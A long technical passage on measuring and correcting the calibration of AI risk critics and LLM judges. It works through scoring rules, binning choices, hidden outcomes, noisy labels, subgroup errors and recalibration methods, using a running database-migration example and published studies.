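The AUROC distinguishes the company's critic from the constant critic. The 100 bad changes and 900 good ones make 90,000 pairs of one bad and one good change. The company's critic gave the bad change the higher estimate in 49,200 pairs and gave both changes the same estimate in 34,600. Ties count half, so its AUROC is (49,200 + 17,300)/90,000 = 0.74. The constant critic ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

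However, the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If the critic replaced 2%, 20% and 60% with 92%, 95% and 99%, the AUROC would still be 0.74. Good ranking is therefore not evidence of good calibration, or vice versa.

The Brier score, which averages squared errors, is sensitive to both. Of the 800 changes with a 2% estimate, the 40 that went wrong contribute 0.98² each and the other 760 contribute 0.02² each. The average over all 1,000 changes is 0.075. The constant critic scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which is worse.

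### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a critic gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If the true risk is p and the critic gives q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the critic, and the second is smallest when q equals p. The absolute difference between estimate and outcome, used instead of the squared difference, lacks this property. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 whenever the true risk is below 50%, so a company that used it to choose a critic would favor one that called nearly everything safe. ECE isn't proper either, since the constant critic gets a perfect result without distinguishing riskier changes from safer ones.

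Log loss is the other common proper score. Each change contributes −ln of the probability that the critic gave to what actually happened. A change that goes wrong after a 2% estimate costs −ln 0.02 = 3.9, and after a 0.1% estimate it costs 6.9. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between these two mistakes (0.960 and 0.998). Here are the results for four critics on the same 1,000 changes:

| Critic | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
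|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's critic | 0.024 | 0.0747 | 0.281 | 0.74 |
| Always 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| The company's critic, with 5% in place of 2% | 0 | 0.0740 | 0.268 | 0.74 |
| The company's critic, with 0.1% in place of 2% | 0.039 | 0.0759 | 0.386 | 0.74 |

The last critic understates the risk of most changes by a factor of fifty. Its Brier score is still far better than the constant critic's, but its log loss is worse. Log loss is therefore a more useful warning than the Brier score when a very low estimate can trigger something irreversible.

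A few cases can dominate the log loss. If a change goes wrong after an estimate of exactly 0%, the log loss is infinite, so researchers limit how extreme an estimate can be. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines the verdicts of many judge models, uses limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, so the loss on a single case cannot exceed 6.9. Afrin and Shihab use a limit of one in a million, which raises that maximum to 13.8. Published log losses that use different limits may not be comparable.

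### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score splits into three parts. If every change in a group has the same estimate, and o is the overall rate at which changes go wrong, then

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first part is the calibration error, with squared gaps instead of the absolute gaps in ECE. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' observed rates differ from the overall rate. It is larger when the critic separates risky changes from safe ones, so it lowers the score. The third is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate. For the company's critic,

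0.0007 − 0.0160 + 0.0900 = 0.0747.

For the constant critic, the first two parts are 0 and only the 0.09 remains. The company's critic gets most of its advantage from the 50 changes it rated at 60%, which account for 0.0125 of the 0.016 in resolution.

The split also shows that the error in the low estimates barely affects the Brier score. Correcting the low estimates from 2% to 5% would improve the score by 0.0007, or about 1%. A company that compared critics by Brier score alone could easily choose one with slightly better resolution but much worse estimates just below the company's limit.

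Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score means little without the base rate. If only 1% of changes went wrong, a critic that always estimated 1% would score 0.0099, far better than 0.0747, but would be useless. The improvement over always guessing the base rate on the same data is more informative. For the company's critic, that improvement is (0.0900 − 0.0747)/0.0900, or 17%.

### How the choice of groups changes ECE

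Real critics give many different estimates, so someone has to decide how to group them. Suppose another critic splits the 800 low-risk changes in two. It gives 400 of them a 1% risk, and 30 go wrong (7.5%). It gives the other 400 a 9% risk, and 10 go wrong (2.5%). If one group covers all estimates from 0% to 10%, the average estimate and the observed rate are both 5%, so the gap is zero even though the critic gave the lower estimate to the changes that went wrong more often. With separate groups, each gap is 6.5 points, and together they add 0.052 to the ECE.

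Very small groups cause the opposite problem. Suppose 1,000 changes each have a true risk of 10%, and a critic's estimates are all almost exactly right. If the changes are divided into 100 groups of ten, a typical group will have zero, one or two failures, so its observed rate will be 0%, 10% or 20%. The ECE will average about 0.07 by chance alone, nearly three times the figure for the company's critic.

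The usual choice is to sort the estimates into ten groups of equal width, but most of a critic's estimates may then fall into the first group, from 0% to 10%. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) instead uses groups with equal numbers of cases, which avoids nearly empty groups. It would make more sense for the company to put the boundaries where its decisions change, for example at 1%, 5% and 20%, and to fix them before looking at the outcomes.

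Radharapu and colleagues, who use probes on a judge's internal activations, rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't require grouping the changes. The calculation sorts the changes by estimate and keeps a running total of outcome minus estimate, divided by the number of changes. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total. For the critic with the reversed order, the total rises to about 0.026 over the first 400 changes and falls back to zero over the next 400, so the statistic detects the error that the wide group hid.

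Their version of the formula gives more weight to high-scoring cases, because their scores measure confidence in a verdict and a system would keep the confident verdicts. A company that applied the same formula to risk estimates would give the least weight to low-risk changes, which are the ones it runs unattended. It should instead weight cases by the probability that the change is safe, or leave them unweighted.

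### What studies of model judges have found

Most studies measure judges, which give a verdict and their confidence that it is right. A judge that is overconfident in its "safe" verdicts understates the risk. These studies use benchmarks with known answers, so they measure mistakes in judgment, not harm.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They asked each model for its choice and its confidence from 0 to 100. The last column of this table is the Brier score that a constant guess, equal to the model's own accuracy, would have earned:

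| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Only two of the 14 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, did better than the constant guess. For the other 12, someone who knew the model's overall accuracy would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence.

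Tian and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, with ten answers per question, which improved calibration for some models and worsened it for others. The ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.144 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose from 0.180 to 0.345 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's log loss rose much more, from 0.69 to 6.12, as happens when all ten samples agree on a wrong answer and the method assigns that answer a probability of 1.

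Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%, although random guessing would be right about half the time. Tian and colleagues don't explain these low scores. If the grading was stricter than a choice between two answers, it made the models look more overconfident than they were.

They also propose a measure called TH-Score, which counts only judgments with a stated confidence within ten points of either end of the scale. It rises with both the number of these judgments and their accuracy. Focusing on extreme estimates is sensible, because those are the ones a system acts on automatically. But the score isn't proper, because a judge that is right 70% of the time would score above zero by reporting 99% confidence in every judgment and exactly zero by reporting its true 70%.

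Measured calibration depends as much on the difficulty of the benchmark as on the model. Radharapu and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a judge for its confidence on two benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.007 on RewardBench, which is easy enough that near-certainty looked justified, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. The company could be similarly misled if it tested its critic on a month of routine indexes and then relied on it for migrations.

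Newer models do better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested 15 language-model judges on JudgeBench, on RewardBench and on HaluEval, where the judge decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra was right 93.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.048, compared with 0.064 for a constant guess. (Li and colleagues add up the squared errors for both possible verdicts, so all their Brier scores appear here at half the published value.) This table gives the AUROC of each judge's confidence for detecting its own mistakes:

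| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5 (87.4% against 88.9%), but its confidence was much less useful. It gave at least 90% confidence to 68% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra. Reviewing only the verdicts below 90% confidence would therefore have missed most of Gemini's mistakes.

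Even a strong judge becomes unreliable without evidence. When GPT-5.4 judged whether 200 general answers contained false claims, with no reference text, it agreed with the human labels 56% of the time. Its average confidence was 96%, and its AUROC was 0.51. It had scored 0.91 on JudgeBench. This is another reason to give the critic the script, the traffic figures and the record of past migrations instead of relying on what it remembers.

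The prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide whether a source supported a text in each of 2,700 examples. The ECE fell from 8.9% to 3.8% when Hsiao warned the model in the prompt that it had been overconfident and told it to argue both sides before deciding. A calibration result is therefore specific to the model and prompt tested, and the company should measure again whenever it changes either.

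Hsiao also measures how evenly scores are spread from 0 to 1, because a judge that uses only two or three values can have a low ECE without being informative. The concern is valid, but an even spread isn't a good target for a risk critic. If 90% of changes are safe, most estimates should be low, and a critic that gave random numbers would have a perfect spread. Resolution is a better measure because it improves only if different estimates correspond to different outcomes.

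Small models can be much worse. Afrin and Shihab had eight models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters rate answers in eight areas, from school mathematics to code. The models' Brier scores averaged 0.414, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The models had to give a number without reasoning first, so these results are close to a worst case.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The 1,000-change example assumes that the company knows how every change turned out, which it won't in ordinary use. With a limit of 5%, the 800 changes with a 2% estimate run, and the 200 with higher estimates go to an administrator, who may stop or rewrite them. The company then has outcomes for only one row of the table. It can see that the 2% estimate is too low, but it can't tell whether the 20% and 60% estimates are right. If the administrator repairs a script and it then runs smoothly, that result is no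 evidence about the original script, which is the one the critic scored.

The company can estimate the missing rows by running a random sample of the blocked changes on a copy of the database. Suppose it tests one in five, which is 30 of the changes the critic rated at 20% risk and 10 of those it rated at 60%, and six in each group go wrong. Each tested change represents five blocked changes, so the company's best estimate is 30 failures in each group, as in the full table. A program should draw the sample, because an administrator would naturally pick the most interesting cases. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Six failures in 30 tests are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

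A copy also won't show every kind of harm. An outage may depend on traffic that nobody thought to reproduce, so an engineer should examine some of the blocked changes as well. If an action is easy to reverse, such as building an index, the company could let a small random share of the blocked ones run for real, but it should never do this with dropping a table.

Approved changes can have hidden outcomes too. If a correction to customer addresses introduces errors, nobody may notice until parcels go missing weeks later, and until then the change counts as a success. So the company needs to audit approved changes at random, and it should leave each change out of the table until enough time has passed for any harm to appear.

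### Labels from another model

Having engineers decide what went wrong in every case would be expensive, so the company may have a model label the outcomes from the logs. Such labels can be about as good as an expert's. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three models scored 341 items from answers to legal questions. Individual attorneys agreed with the attorneys' majority on 83.4% of the items, and after correcting for chance agreement, all three models agreed with the majority at least as well as individual attorneys did. GPT-5.4 had 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels of answers as correct or incorrect with those of two people and GPT-5.5. Agreement among all four was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

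When failures are rare, though, even a good labeler can badly distort the table. Suppose it flags 90% of the changes that went wrong and 5% of those that didn't. Among the 800 changes with a 2% estimate, it flags 36 of the 40 real failures and 38 of the 760 harmless changes. That makes 74 apparent failures, more than half of them false, and an observed rate of 9.25%, almost twice the true 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this kind of bias with a smaller sample that people have labeled, which reveals how often the model's labels are wrong. If the labeler recognizes a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless changes, then

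true rate = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f) = (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 5%.

Their confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in both samples, which matters a great deal for rare failures. If f were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 6.1%, so the company has to know the labeler's false alarm rate quite precisely. It should also estimate s and f separately for each type of change, since a labeler may recognize an outage more reliably than a lost order.

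Wrong labels can even reverse a comparison between two critics. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a service that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. On 240 HaluEval answers, JEV appeared to be better calibrated. A human check of the disputed answers then changed 28 of the labels:

| | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, original labels | 0.070 | 0.123 |
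| ECE, corrected labels | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Brier score, original labels | 0.088 | 0.123 |
| Brier score, corrected labels | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The estimates themselves stayed the same. The corrected figures probably make both judges look better than they are, because apart from a few control cases, the annotators reviewed only answers on which at least one judge had disagreed with the label. They would have missed most of the wrong labels that both judges agreed with.

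A labeler built on the critic's model creates a similar risk. If neither detects that a migration lost three orders, the critic's low risk estimate will agree with the label "fine". In the same way, the error figure from Rajput and colleagues' verifier was low because it left out the errors the verifier had accepted. The company should have people check a random sample of the labels, including those that agree with the critic.

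### Harms that are too rare to count

Suppose 300 changes run without a failure. If the true risk were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. In general, after n changes without a failure, the company can put the risk below about 3/n with the same confidence, so confirming a risk below 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes. A single failure raises the number needed for the 1% claim from about 300 to about 475.

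These changes also have to resemble the ones whose risk the company wants to know. Successfully adding 300 indexes is no evidence that dropping a table is safe. In the earlier example, the critic estimated a 0.5% risk for dropping the old orders table. To confirm that estimate directly, the company would need to make about 600 similar drops without a loss, and it may never make that many.

Small samples can also make a bad estimate look right. If the critic estimates a 2% risk but the true risk is 5%, a sample of 100 changes will still have two or fewer failures about 12% of the time.

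The company can get more information by rehearsing dangerous operations many times on copies, with deliberate faults such as a lost connection halfway through. It can also count near misses, such as locks that lasted several seconds or backups that someone had to use, which are much more common than lost orders. Near misses are a useful substitute only if they tend to come before the real harm, which the company should check against past incidents. It can also combine its records with those of other teams that run the same kind of migration. Where the evidence is still thin, it should record "below 1%, no failures in 300" instead of an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

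### Bad subgroups behind a good average

The row with the 20% estimates looked perfect, with 30 failures in 150 changes. But suppose that 100 of these changes corrected records and 50 altered columns:

| Type of change | Estimate | Changes | Went wrong | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record corrections | 20% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Altered columns | 20% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Both | 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% |

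The critic greatly overstates the risk of one type and understates that of the other. These errors cancel out, so neither the overall ECE nor the reliability table reveals them.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found a similar pattern in their own judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. After they adjusted it on mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.048 on those problems and 0.142 on code. Before the adjustment, answers it rated above 90% were right 87% of the time in mathematics, 94% on a broad knowledge test, and only 74% in code. They suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't detect a rare input that makes the program fail. The same limit would affect a critic that judges migration scripts only by reading them.

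Their judge also did worse on a set of hard mathematics problems. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its average estimate of the probability that an answer was correct was 28%, when only 17% of the answers were correct.

The remedy is to report the table separately for each type of action, and for hard and easy work within a type if there are enough cases. The company should choose the types in advance, because if it splits the data 40 ways afterwards, a few groups will look bad by chance. The table should also show the plausible range of the true failure rate for each small group. For the altered columns, 25 failures in 50 fit a true rate between about 37% and 63%, which is a wide range but clearly excludes 20%.

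Separate tables also help when the mix of the solver's work changes. If next month's changes with a 20% estimate include 50 record corrections and 100 altered columns, and each type fails as often as before, about 52 of the 150 (35%) will go wrong. In a combined table, the critic will seem much worse, although its estimates for each type are as accurate as before.

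## Correcting a miscalibrated critic

The company's critic estimated a 2% risk for each of 800 changes, but 5% of them went wrong. The company can adjust the critic's estimates with a formula fitted to past outcomes, or it can train the critic to give better ones. Using a formula takes much less work, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Three formulas for converting estimates

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The formula is

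corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b.

The number b moves all the estimates up or down, and the number a spreads them out or pulls them together. The company chooses the values of a and b that give the lowest log loss on changes whose outcomes it knows. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b = 0 and a = 1/T, so only the temperature T needs fitting. A temperature above 1 pulls every estimate toward 50%.

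Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher estimate never means a lower risk. It sorts the changes by estimate and fits the outcomes with a step function that never decreases. Where a group with higher estimates failed less often than the group below it, the method merges the two. One critic in the last section estimated a 1% risk for 400 changes and a 9% risk for 400 others, but 7.5% of the first group went wrong and 2.5% of the second. Isotonic regression would give all 800 a risk of 5%.

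These are the results of fitting each method to the 1,000 changes in the company's reliability table:

| Critic's estimate | Observed rate | Temperature (T = 1.29) | Platt (a = 0.73, b = −0.15) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 54% | 60% |

All three methods correct most of the error in the low estimates. Platt and temperature scaling introduce small errors in the higher estimates, because one or two parameters can't fit three groups exactly. Isotonic regression fits perfectly, but only because it has a separate value for each group. With a limit of 5%, the difference between 4.7% and 5% would decide whether 800 changes run unattended, but the data can't show whether the true rate is below the limit, since it could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%.

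Another weakness of temperature scaling for risk estimates is that it always leaves 50% at 50%. If a critic overstated every risk, a temperature below 1 would lower the estimates under 50% but raise the ones above it.

### How many labels each method needs

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on older kinds of machine-learning model and examined how much data each method needs. The usual advice since then, which *Labels in Extremes* (2024) repeats, is that isotonic regression works well with plenty of data but overfits small samples, for which Platt scaling is safer because it has only two parameters.

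Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested this on their model, Laya. It reads a text and a list of options, such as categories of support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. They sorted 1,065 questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a correction to each group and measured the average ECE of the groups on questions they had held back. The second column below shows how many labels per group each method needed to cut that error by about a third. The third column estimates how many of those labels were for questions Laya got wrong, based on its 31% error rate. The last column roughly estimates how many changes would contain as many failures if only 5% of changes went wrong.

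| Method | Labels per group | Mistakes among them | Changes needed at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| Platt | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 25 | 490 |

These are bare minimums. With 40 or more labels per group, Platt scaling beat temperature scaling, and with up to 320 it reached an error of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. The number of failures matters more than the total number of labels. If the company has seen 20 failures, the expected number could plausibly be from 12 to 31, so even the overall level of risk is uncertain by about half.

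Platt scaling isn't always the better choice for small samples, despite the advice to prefer it. Isotonic regression did better in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which corrected image classifiers for rare categories with only tens of labels. Harm is also rare, so the company should try both methods and compare them on changes that weren't used to fit either one.

The correction must be tested on changes that weren't used to fit it. Isotonic regression brought Khan and Misri's error down to zero on the data used for fitting, but the error was 0.108 on held-back questions. They used cross-fitting, which splits the data into five parts, fits the correction on four, applies it to the fifth and rotates until every question has been corrected by a fit that excluded it. In the smallest group, with 25 questions, isotonic regression turned every confidence into exactly 0 or 1. A risk critic corrected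 this way could give a migration a risk of 0%, which would pass any limit, so the company should set a minimum estimate.

### Why conversion doesn't improve discrimination

If the critic gives a routine index and a dangerous migration the same 2% risk, any formula that uses only that estimate will give both the same corrected risk. As long as the slope a is positive, Platt and temperature scaling keep the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC of the company's critic stays at 0.74. Isotonic regression can turn a wrong order into a tie, but it can't find differences that the critic missed.

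A correction can improve the overall ranking only if it uses extra information, such as the type of change. Among the changes that the critic rated at 20%, 5% of record corrections and 50% of altered columns went wrong. Separate corrections for the two types would rank the altered columns as riskier.

Fitting one correction to a mixture of questions can make calibration worse. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 11 or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. When Khan and Misri fitted a single temperature to all the questions, the overall ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Separate temperatures lowered it to 0.039. They also looked for the lowest confidence cut-off that would keep Laya's error rate on the questions it answered at about 10%. A single cut-off let it answer 6.9% of the questions using the original confidences and 46.3%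 using the corrected ones. But a separate cut-off for each group, with no correction, let it answer 45.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from treating the groups separately.

### Training a step scorer on real chances of success

Training can give a critic information that no conversion formula contains. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, did this for process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The probability of reaching the right answer depends on which solver finishes the work. The scorer has no information about that, yet people often read its scores as this probability.

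They therefore measured it. For each of 500 math questions, a solver wrote eight solutions. From the end of each step, the solver then finished the solution eight more times. If three of the eight completions were correct, the estimated chance of success at that point was 3/8. This takes a lot of computation (320,000 completions if each solution has ten steps), but a fraction is much more informative than a single success or failure. The database company could do something similar by finishing a half-completed migration many times on copies of the database, under different traffic.

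The researchers then fine-tuned the scorer to predict these fractions. It gives three estimates, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For the quantile β, when the measured chance is p and the scorer predicts r, the loss is

β × (p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − p) if r is too high.

With β = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. The scorer's best output is therefore a cautious estimate that the true chance exceeds about 90% of the time.

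Here is the ECE of one scorer before and after this training, for four of the six solvers. MATH500 resembles the training questions, while the AIME competition problems are much harder:

| Solver | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
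| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The improvement on AIME is large, but the 0.004 is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solves almost none of these problems and a scorer only has to predict failure. On MATH500 the gains for the better solvers were small. For two of the six solvers, the error rose slightly when Park and colleagues gave every range of estimates equal weight. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a similar method based on histograms worked for some weak solvers but mostly failed on AIME. Park and colleagues suggest this is because those methods make the same correction to equal scores, whereas the fine-tuned scorer can account for the type of question and how far the solution has got.

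They used the new estimates to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p).

For C = 99%, the formula gives 7 samples when p is 50% and 44 when p is 10%. The method used the cautious 10% estimate for p and drew at most 64 samples. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, it was right 85.7% of the time and used 31% of the samples, while always drawing 64 gave 86.4%. The uncorrected scorer overestimated p so much that the formula gave about one sample per question, and accuracy was no better than for a single attempt. On AIME, the method saved little, using between 91% and 100% of the samples.

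The formula assumes that something can recognize the right answer among the N candidates. With an imperfect verifier, giving the most samples to the hardest tasks is risky, because accepted answers to those tasks are the most likely to be wrong. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead give up or call a better model when the estimate is very low.

### Putting a scoring rule in the reward

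Models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer, so nothing discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q as well, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

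If the answer is right with probability p and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p², so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly stated 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% stated confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers. A separate critic can't change the proposal it scores, so the company could train it with either rule.

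The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). In mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, also with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Unlike conversion, the training also improved discrimination. The AUROC on the fact questions was 0.69, while the ordinarily trained model's was at chance level.

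On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 after ordinary training, but much too high for a company that has to tell a 2% risk from a 5% one.

A separate critic did about as well on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. This critic's ECE was 0.07 on the fact questions and 0.10 in mathematics, where it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The critic did worse on unfamiliar questions, and it requires running two models.

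### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a combined reward can hurt accuracy. The model's most confident solutions are also more likely to be right, so training that makes an overconfident model write fewer of them can also reduce its right answers. This is consistent with the proof that honesty and accuracy go together in the best possible model, because their argument is about training before the model reaches that point.

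Their remedy is to have the model write its reasoning first and its confidence afterwards, with a separate reward for each part. The reward for the confidence only changes how the model writes the confidence. These are averages over five math benchmarks for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
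| Combined reward of Damani and colleagues | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separate rewards clearly gave the best accuracy, but their calibration was only slightly better than the combined reward's. It is less clear how much the combined reward lowers accuracy. The average loss in the table is only 0.9 points, though the model trained on right answers alone reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that competition has only 30 problems.

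In theory, the confidence reward is flawed because it uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts that were right. Suppose that the two count equally, the solver is right 70% of the time and it can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Because right answers are more common, the average reward is highest when the solver states a confidence of 85% rather than 70%.

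Ma and colleagues also tried adding a classifier after ordinary training, but it helped little, with an average ECE of 0.271. Their classifier was a small network that received only statistics about the generated tokens. Damani and colleagues got good results from their second model, which was a full language model that read the question and the solution. A critic probably has to read the work to judge it well.

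### Training on written criticism

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on explanations instead of numbers. A model answered 2,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o, which could see the reference solutions, then wrote a critique of each response, explaining whether the confidence was too high or too low given the reasoning. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model to write such critiques itself.

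On questions that combine several facts, the ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.176 for one model and from 0.226 to 0.179 for another. Fine-tuning on suggested confidence scores without critiques brought it no lower than 0.235 and 0.193. Asking the models to criticize their own confidence, without training, made both models' calibration slightly worse. On questions about single facts, the critiques made almost no difference, perhaps because there was little reasoning to criticize.

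Better accuracy may explain much of the improvement in calibration. The first model's accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points while its ECE fell by 8.5, and the second's rose by 3.9 while its ECE fell by 4.7. An overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. Discrimination also improved a little, with AUROCs rising from 0.56 to 0.63 and from 0.61 to 0.64.

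On altered math problems, the first model's AUROC rose from 0.27 to 0.33. It was still more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.67.

### Training a solver with calibrated estimates

Calibration can also matter when a solver learns from the critic's estimates. A solver changes as it learns, so a critic that was well calibrated at the start may not stay that way. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with their judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted Platt's two parameters on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models. They then kept the parameters fixed while they trained a small solver on math problems, using the judge's estimate as the reward.

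Over the 25,600 answers the solver wrote during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and corrected in the same way, but read in the ordinary way from next-token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. The average reward stayed slightly below the solver's true accuracy throughout, so the solver doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the judge.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
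|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The solver performed as well after training with the calibrated judge as after training with the answer key. The judge saw no reference answers, so it is useful for work that has no answer key. But it is unclear whether better calibration was the reason for this result, because the calibrated judge's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could easily be luck (p = 0.16). The solver learned from groups of eight answers, and in 57% of them all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so a judge better at telling right from wrong had little chance to help.

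The judge was overconfident (28% stated, 17% true) on hard problems that the solver mostly failed. A solver trained only on these problems reached 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% with the answer key, although this difference could be luck. The correction's two parameters were fitted to a much easier mix, in which 36% of the answers were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. They haven't tried this yet, but refitting with 100 new labels for code reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

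The researchers work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, and each result comes from a single training run with one solver. It would be good for other groups to repeat the experiment with different models and tasks.

### What happens after the verifier has filtered the proposals

A change elsewhere in the system can also make a critic miscalibrated. Suppose the critic's estimates are right for the changes the solver proposes, and the company then starts showing it only the changes the verifier has accepted. The verifier accepts 30% of unsafe changes and 95% of safe ones. Assuming that the unsafe changes are exactly the ones that go wrong, the 150 changes with a 20% risk include 30 unsafe ones and 120 safe ones. The verifier accepts 9 of the unsafe ones and 114 of the safe ones, so the risk among the accepted changes falls to 9/123, or 7.3%.

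By the odds rule for added checks, a "yes" from the verifier multiplies the odds that a change is bad by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32:

| Correct risk before the verdict | Risk after the verifier accepts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 14% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 32% |

If the company kept its 5% limit and the old estimates, it would send the administrator all accepted changes rated between 5% and 14%, even though their risk is now below the limit.

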